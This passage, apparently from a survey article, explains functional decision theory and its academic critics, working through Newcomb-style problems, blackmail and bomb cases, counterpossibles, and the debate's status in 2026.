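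In a harder case for FDT, Soares and Levinstein admit that people who follow its advice may do worse on average. A citizen is deciding whether to shoot a tyrant. One person in five has a lesion that gives them the nerve to shoot but makes their hands shake. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot, and they always miss, which is worth −30. Of the rest, 10% shoot, and they always hit, which is worth 10. People who shoot therefore average about −16.7, and people who don't get 0. On their reading, shooting is still the right choice under FDT, because the citizen's decision doesn't affect whether she has the lesion, so the expected value of shooting is 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2.

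They attribute the shooters' losses to factors outside FDT's control, much as two-boxers explain their own poverty. So comparing which agents end up richer cannot decide between the theories unless the two sides first agree on which correlations a decision controls.

### Leaving $1,000 in plain sight

FDT differs from both older theories in Gary Drescher's transparent Newcomb problem, where the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor, still right 99% of the time, puts $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicts that the agent will leave the $1,000 behind on seeing that both boxes are full. The agent then sees that both boxes are full.

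CDT and EDT agents take both boxes, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000, while an FDT agent leaves the $1,000. The table gives the agent's payoffs, assuming that she would take both boxes if she found box B empty.

| On seeing a full box, she would | Predictor right (99%) | Predictor wrong (1%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | Full: $1,000,000 | Empty: $1,000 | $990,010 |
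| Take both boxes | Empty: $1,000 | Full: $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

(Yudkowsky and Soares misprint part of the second sum, $10,010, as "$110,00".) She uses these figures even while looking at the money. When she imagines taking both boxes, she imagines her function giving a different output, and in that case she would probably be looking at an empty box.

Most philosophers think it is rational to take both boxes here, but many people think that Parfit's hitchhiker should pay the driver. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that these are the same problem. If the driver detects lies 99% of the time and death is as bad as losing $1,000,000, an agent who would pay loses $10,990 on average, and one who wouldn't loses $990,000. Adding $1,001,000 to each figure gives the two totals in the table. They suspect that people judge the cases differently because dying in a desert is vivid and cheating a rescuer seems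 wrong. That may be so, but if people pay out of gratitude, their willingness to pay does not support a theory for selfish agents.

The same reasoning leads FDT agents to refuse some blackmail. A blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, costing the victim $1,000,000, unless the victim pays $1,000. The secret would hurt the blackmailer too, so she starts the program only if she predicts payment. If she wrongly predicts payment 0.09% of the time, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average and a policy of paying costs $1,000. An FDT agent therefore refuses, even once the blackmail letter has arrived and refusing will cost $1,000,000. If the error rate is above 0.1%, the agent pays. (The paper gives 0.011% as an example of such a rate, presumably a slip for 0.11%.) The agent would also pay if the blackmailer started the program regardless of her prediction.

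### Three arguments and a test of fairness

Yudkowsky and Soares defend leaving the $1,000 in three ways. The first, from precommitment, is close to the argument in Yudkowsky's 2010 paper. Followers of CDT and EDT would bind themselves in advance to leave the money, and if doing so is rational, it should also be rational to act predictably as if they had. The second, from the value of information, is that a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something. A follower of EDT one-boxes when box B is opaque and two-boxes when she can see that it is full, so she would pay for a blindfold. On the figures above, being able to see costs her $979,000. This argument does not apply to CDT, which recommends taking both boxes whether or not she can see inside.

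The authors put most weight on the argument from utility, that FDT agents get more of what they want. They say that everyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, and that it would be strange if parents had to hide textbooks on the correct theory of rationality from their children. A two-boxer could also be glad and still deny that the daughter's choices are rational.

Two-boxers also complain that Newcomb's problem is rigged against rational people. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that some problems are unfair, such as one in which a predictor scans agents' brains and punishes those who follow CDT. But Newcomb's predictor responds only to the predicted act, as Yudkowsky had argued in 2008. In MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), Soares adds that if it is unfair to criticize CDT for a choice like this, it is hard to see how anyone could criticize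 any choice.

The authors call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. They know of no fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival. "Behaviour" has to include what she would have done in other circumstances, because in the transparent problem an agent can find box B empty on account of what she would have done had it been full. The authors admit that they cannot yet define fairness precisely, and give the example of a game that punishes anyone who acts in the same way as a copy of a particular FDT agent. That agent always loses, while others may win. The game seems unfair to her, yet it responds only to acts. Without a better definition, it is hard to test the claim that FDT wins every fair problem.

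### The missing method

Each of these calculations starts from a diagram that someone drew by hand. Yudkowsky and Soares concede, as Arbital does, that nobody has a general method for finding out what depends on a logical fact, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. They are also unsure whether the kind of diagram they use, which Judea Pearl developed for causes, can represent these dependencies.

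Soares and Levinstein say that FDT needs an account of when two different algorithms are similar enough to vary together, but they don't have one. The paper's simple examples make this gap easy to miss. In its diagrams, a predictor who is right 99% of the time computes the agent's own function and has a 1% chance of error, while real predictors use rougher methods.

FDT also requires agents to reason about counterpossibles, which are logically impossible suppositions, such as a function giving an output that it does not give. Yudkowsky and Soares call this problem "technical rather than philosophical", since mathematicians reason sensibly about conjectures that may be false. But a mathematician working on an open conjecture doesn't know whether it is true. An FDT agent may be practically certain that she will one-box and still have to work out what would happen if she didn't. A footnote in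 MIRI's March announcement similarly distinguishes between uncertainty about logic and reasoning from logical falsehoods.

In his MIRI exchange, Soares defends FDT by arguing that every decision theory requires imagining impossibilities. A deterministic program compares several acts but can perform only one, and a CDT agent who flees from Death is imagining that a perfect predictor will make a mistake. In his view, the theories differ only in which impossibilities they require agents to imagine. But a CDT agent can imagine a different physical act without imagining different mathematics. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles.

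## Objections from academic philosophers, and the replies

A philosophy journal rejected Yudkowsky and Soares's paper after at least one round of revisions. One referee, the decision theorist Wolfgang Schwarz, had recommended major revisions and resubmission. He published much of his report in a blog post, *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He thought the paper made a significant point and could have been published after a few more rounds, but he found it unclear and often inaccurate. He denied that the journal had rejected it because Yudkowsky and Soares were outsiders, since leading journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions.

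The companion paper, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, did better. Soares and Levinstein published this account of FDT in *The Journal of Philosophy*, a leading journal, in May 2020.

Some of Schwarz's complaints were about scholarship. The paper did not mention David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* or Justin Fisher's "Disposition-Based Decision Theory", which proposed similar ideas in response to similar cases. It also treated CDT and EDT as though everyone agreed that both fail, when each has defenders who accept its verdicts or dispute the examples. Revision could have fixed those faults, but his objections to the theory itself are harder to answer.

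### Paying a blackmailer

Schwarz imagines that you have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and a blackmailer demands a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely reliable, but not infallible, at predicting whether you would pay, and you will never face a similar situation, so refusing won't deter anyone. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay. FDT can tell you to refuse, because blackmailers who foresee a refusal mostly leave you alone. Schwarz replies that this is now irrelevant, because you are already being blackmailed and nothing you choose will change that.

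A commenter on Schwarz's blog objected that an FDT agent would pay if the demand were small enough compared with the blackmailer's error rate. That is true, but it only narrows Schwarz's objection, which requires just one case where refusing is the better policy. If ruin costs $1,000,000, refusing to pay $1 is still the better policy when the blackmailer wrongly targets fewer than one refuser in a million.

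Other defenders said the case could not arise. In the LessWrong thread *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)*, from January 2019, one argued that nobody would have blackmailed an agent who was going to refuse, and that failing in an impossible situation does not count against a theory.

Soares had defended a similar idea in a 2017 exchange on MIRI's website, before either critique appeared. He imagines an agent who can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would normally do, and she then needs a $1,000 hospital visit. She is told that she takes the $100 if and only if a ray has hit her. An EDT agent therefore takes the $1, and what she was told is true. CDT and FDT agents take the $100 anyway, which shows that it was false. Soares holds that the purpose of a decision theory is to make bad situations inconsistent with the agent's behaviour.

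The defence that FDT agents would never face these cases works best when predictors are perfect. Schwarz answered that all his cases allow for error, so FDT agents can end up in them. Yudkowsky and Soares also tell agents to refuse some blackmailers who predict imperfectly, so their defenders can't dismiss every such case as impossible.

Defenders of FDT can still say that the cases raised against it are rare and that a policy should be judged across all the cases where it applies. Schwarz grants that purely selfish FDT agents often do better than purely selfish CDT agents on average across a population. But he prefers to judge the theories by their results across a wide range of problems, however the agent came to face them. By that test, he says, selfish CDT agents generally do better. He admits that he can't prove his test is the right one.

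A LessWrong user, dxu, tried to explain why the history of a situation matters. Suppose a superintelligence gives you $500 if it predicts that you would beat Garry Kasparov at chess. The money depends on a game that never takes place. Similarly, a blackmailer's decision depends on what you would do in a situation that may exist only in the blackmailer's imagination. dxu argued that if you find yourself refusing to pay, you are probably the imagined version, and your refusal protects the real one.

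Schwarz replied that he was sure he was real. Another LessWrong commenter made a stronger objection. If you might be a conscious simulation, and you care about the person outside, your refusal could cause that person to escape blackmail. CDT can recommend refusing for that reason too, so this version of the argument doesn't favour FDT.

### The bomb

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), William MacAskill describes a case in which following FDT means choosing a painful death. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will slowly burn you to death if you take that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of you and put the bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that you would take Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion predictions, and she left a note saying that she predicted Right. You are the last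 person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your actions again.

According to MacAskill, under FDT you should take Left. A policy of taking Left costs nothing unless the predictor errs, while a policy of taking Right almost always costs $100. At those odds, Left is the better policy unless avoiding the fire is worth more than $10²⁶ to you. MacAskill thinks taking Left violates a basic principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which you should take the act with the highest payoff if you are certain what situation you are in and what each act would bring.

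Abram Demski of MIRI replied that the objection resembles a gambler's complaint about a good bet after losing it at trillion-trillion-to-one odds. Demski also thinks that a decision problem should always specify how agents come to be in it, because theories should be compared over that whole process.

Another MIRI employee, who posts as Vaniver, gave a counterexample to Guaranteed Payoffs. A good predictor bets $2 against your $1 on a fair coin, but will pay you only if it predicts that you would pay after losing. Once you have lost, there is no penalty for backing out, so under Guaranteed Payoffs you should back out. An agent who would back out never collects winnings, while one who would pay gains 50 cents per bet on average.

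*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), gives a variant of the bomb case that can't be dismissed as rare. A predictor puts everyone to sleep and wakes only those it expects to cut off a leg thirty years after waking, for no further benefit. It is right 99.9% of the time, so people who follow FDT nearly always wake up and have to cut off the leg. A defender of FDT can compare this to Parfit's hitchhiker, who is rescued only if the driver predicts he will pay $1,000 afterward, but a reader who finds it absurd to cut off the leg may then also doubt that the hitchhiker should pay.

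One commenter pointed out that MacAskill's description of the bomb case also omits what the simulated version of you saw. If it saw no bomb, you can follow the policy "take Left if it looks empty, and Right if I see a bomb". The predictor would expect you to take Left, and if she made a mistake, you would pay $100 and live. FDT's advice would then be sensible.

The problem returns if the simulation also saw a bomb. The commenter thought a purely selfish agent should then take Right, because the choice makes no difference to her if she is the simulation and saves her life if she is real. Updateless decision theory can't express this kind of selfishness, because it assigns value to whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". The commenter saw this as a problem for applying the theory to humans, but not to an artificial intelligence built without selfish values.

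### Which theory does better

Schwarz uses a case called Procreation to test the claim that FDT agents get more of what they want. A man knows that having a child would make him miserable, though he would rather be miserable than never have existed. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he probably wouldn't exist. If he follows FDT, he therefore has a child and is miserable. A CDT agent in his place stays childless and has a better life.

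Commenters objected that the father can't have faced quite the same choice unless his own existence depended on his father's decision, and so on back through the generations. Schwarz answered that the man needs only some reason to believe his father faced the same choice. Another commenter said the comparison gives the CDT agent an easier problem. This seems right if each father shares his son's theory, because a CDT agent's father would probably have stayed childless too. If the father follows FDT in both cases, the CDT son benefits from a sacrifice he won't make. Which theory does better depends on which comparison is fair.

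The paper's definition of a fair problem doesn't settle whether Newcomb's problem is fair because, as Schwarz points out, the theories differ on what depends on the agent's behaviour. A causal decision theorist can say that the problem is unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box.

MacAskill complains that the paper switches between several measures of success, including how agents fare over their lives and how they fare on average if they face one problem repeatedly. He argues that the best theory to follow over a lifetime depends on the world the agent lives in. For example, if people burned followers of FDT at the stake, a parent would want their daughter to follow another theory. He adds that no human brain could calculate expected utility for every decision, so the best procedure for a person would be a collection of rough rules.

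Demski proposes a more definite measure, the expected utility of a policy, calculated with the probabilities that held before the agent observed anything. MacAskill objects that if you expected to prefer an avocado sandwich but, after tasting both, prefer hummus, the earlier judgement still seems to favour avocado. Demski replies that the policy "choose whichever I turn out to like" does best even by the earlier probabilities. That answers the example, but it gives a causal decision theorist no reason to keep using those probabilities after looking in the box.

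MacAskill instead uses CDT to assess acts and people separately. On this view, betraying the other player in a prisoner's dilemma may be the right act, even though it is better to be the sort of person who cooperates. Demski replies that this distinction only clarifies a familiar argument for FDT. The argument is that a CDT agent choosing a procedure for future problems would often reject CDT, while an FDT agent would keep FDT. MacAskill can accept this and still deny that the best procedure always picks the right act.

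Schwarz suggests changing what the agent cares about. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, Twinky and her clone each serve five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves ten years. A selfish CDT agent confesses. If Twinky cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own, she adds the two. When the clone is silent, her silence reduces the total from ten years to two. When the clone confesses, the total is ten either way, so silence is now the dominant act. Similarly, a proud agent who would rather bring a blackmailer down than submit will refuse to pay, and blackmailers who know this will avoid her.

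A commenter objected that Schwarz's proposal blurs the difference between an agent's goals and her strategy for achieving them. His agents also behave differently from FDT agents. A proud agent may refuse to pay a blackmailer who would have threatened her however she was going to respond, while an FDT agent would pay. Schwarz's agents still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations practically never arise in a world like ours.

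The field still lacks an agreed measure of how well a decision theory performs. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, criticizes both James Joyce and *Cheating Death in Damascus* for saying which theory gets a case right without giving a formal reason. He proposes imagining that everyone in a population is made to follow a theory, for instance through education, and measuring how well they do. Under certain assumptions, his own new theory does best. This makes claims about performance precise, but Schwarz had already rejected average success across a population as the test of a decision theory.

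### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

Schwarz compares the counterpossible suppositions that FDT requires with proofs by contradiction. In such a proof, a mathematician might suppose that there is a largest prime number and accept whatever follows. Anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT's suppositions worked this way, an agent who supposed that FDT recommended two-boxing could conclude both that the opaque box was empty and that it held $1,000,000.

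He also asks whether an agent who supposes that FDT gives a different answer to one problem can assume that its answers to other problems stay the same. If she can't, FDT might recommend an act because of the benefits of some other act in an unrelated problem.

These questions also affect Yudkowsky and Soares's claim in the paper that Joyce's representation theorem for CDT can easily be adapted to FDT. The theorem derives the rule of maximizing expected utility from simpler conditions on an agent's preferences and beliefs. Schwarz gives two reasons to doubt that the adaptation is easy. First, the theorem requires an agent's probabilities to remain coherent when she supposes something, but here she would be certain of a falsehood and also of the arithmetic that rules it out. Second, it requires her to be certain that an act takes place when she supposes it, but if she supposes that FDT recommends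 refusing blackmail, she should expect that nobody blackmails her and that she has nothing to refuse.

Schwarz wonders why the agent can't suppose something possible, such as "I am the kind of agent who takes one box." Kocurek (2024), in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, develops a similar idea, although he favours CDT. An agent who doesn't know exactly how she makes decisions can suppose that her algorithm, whichever it is, outputs one-boxing, which is possible because she could have had a different algorithm. Kocurek argues that FDT would still give the answers its supporters want in Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and Death in Damascus.

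Supposing that a function has a different output becomes impossible only if the agent is certain that she runs that function and remains certain while supposing it. Few people are in that position, but a program that can read its own source code might be, so the difficulty is most serious for the kind of agent MIRI had in mind.

Kocurek responds to the worry about coherence for such agents by distinguishing the logical words that the agent uses from those that a theorist uses to describe her. She can suppose a contradiction in her own terms while her probabilities, as the theorist describes them, still obey the usual rules. This may remove Schwarz's first obstacle to adapting Joyce's theorem, but it leaves the second. The agent also needs to know which reinterpretations of her words are reasonable, which Kocurek says is an open question.

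MIRI's side doesn't claim to have solved the problem either. Demski told MacAskill that the problem would seem damning if another theory could avoid it. He argued that CDT couldn't, because physics is mathematics, but later withdrew that argument as too quick. In a comment on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, Wei Dai says it is still unclear what metaphysics would make sense of logical counterfactuals.

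### Predictors, correlations and copies

MacAskill points out that a predictor doesn't have to work through the agent's reasoning. Suppose Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, and the predictor looks only at nationality. FDT appears to treat this as a mere correlation and recommend two-boxing. Since most methods of prediction are closer to this than to running a simulation, MacAskill concludes that FDT would recommend two-boxing in most versions of the problem meant to motivate it.

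Several defenders accept the verdict, because if the predictor never fills the box for English people, an English agent gains nothing by leaving the $1,000. Demski adds that nationality might carry some information about how people reason. If 10% of Scots take two boxes because of a fairy tale they read as children, a Scot who reasons as they do might treat their choices as linked to her own. MacAskill replies that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. This counts against FDT for anyone drawn to it because one-boxers get rich.

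He also imagines turning a mere correlation into a predictor by tiny steps. At some step, FDT must switch from two boxes to one, and he doubts that such a small change could matter so much. Vaniver replies that decisions often switch suddenly. If one hotel's price rises a penny at a time, at some point you will book the other hotel. But at that point the two hotels are almost equally good. A defender of FDT can give a similar reply if dependence comes in degrees, or if the agent is unsure whether the predictor is using her algorithm. With the usual payoffs and a 99% accurate predictor, about a 0.1% chance that it is using her algorithm would be enough to justify one-boxing. If dependence is all or nothing and the agent knows the facts, the hotel comparison doesn't help.

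Whether two systems run the same algorithm may be a matter of interpretation. MacAskill describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. The two calculators compute the same thing if the sign's meaning is reversed abroad, and different things if it isn't. He thinks there is no further fact about which interpretation is right. On a loose enough interpretation, some part of the US economy might happen to run the agent's algorithm too, and she would then have to imagine that part changing with her decision.

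In LessWrong comments on the 2026 essay, one defender of FDT proposed a test in which you assume that your own code outputs "cooperate" and see what you can prove about the other system. If your twin runs a copy of your code with capital and small letters swapped, you can prove that it cooperates too. The test works well for calculators and translated copies, but it is less clear how it applies to a predictor who uses a rough model of you.

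Bentham's Bulldog argues that if FDT counts only exact copies of the agent's algorithm, it doesn't apply to ordinary predictors, and if it counts every algorithm whose output correlates with the agent's, it repeats EDT's mistake. For example, an algorithm might check people for a lesion, then damage the health of those who have it and make them more likely to smoke. Its output would correlate with the decision to smoke, but abstaining wouldn't protect anyone. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) responds by setting counterpossibles aside and replacing the search for an abstract definition of sameness with a practical criterion of equivalence.

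### The dispute in 2026

FDT still has little support among academic decision theorists. Bentham's Bulldog knows of none who accept it, and says that Levinstein does not. A LessWrong commenter objected that many accomplished philosophers now work outside universities and that a significant share of them accept some form of FDT, but neither writer offered a survey.

*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) defends CDT through four problems, running from a lesion that affects people's desires, through one that affects their decision rule, to the standard Newcomb's problem. It argues that FDT should agree with CDT about the second lesion, because nobody else's decision matters there. If so, the two theories begin to disagree only when somebody else's behaviour depends on the agent's decision rule.

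*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) describes the debate as an impasse and treats theories like FDT as being about commitment. On his blog, Schwarz reports noticing something similar among his undergraduates. Those who favoured one box in Newcomb's problem argued that committing to one box would make the $1,000,000 likely to be there. Few of them were following EDT, and many agreed that their reasoning also applied when both boxes were transparent.

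Schwarz still takes both boxes, but a commenter on his FDT post raised a puzzle about CDT that perplexed him. In his version, three pilots with the same information control a plane by majority vote. Each pilot's vote matters only if the other two disagree, which would suggest that radiation had affected one of them and that the plane should divert. CDT therefore seems to require each pilot to vote to divert, even when all three are almost certainly fine and should carry on.
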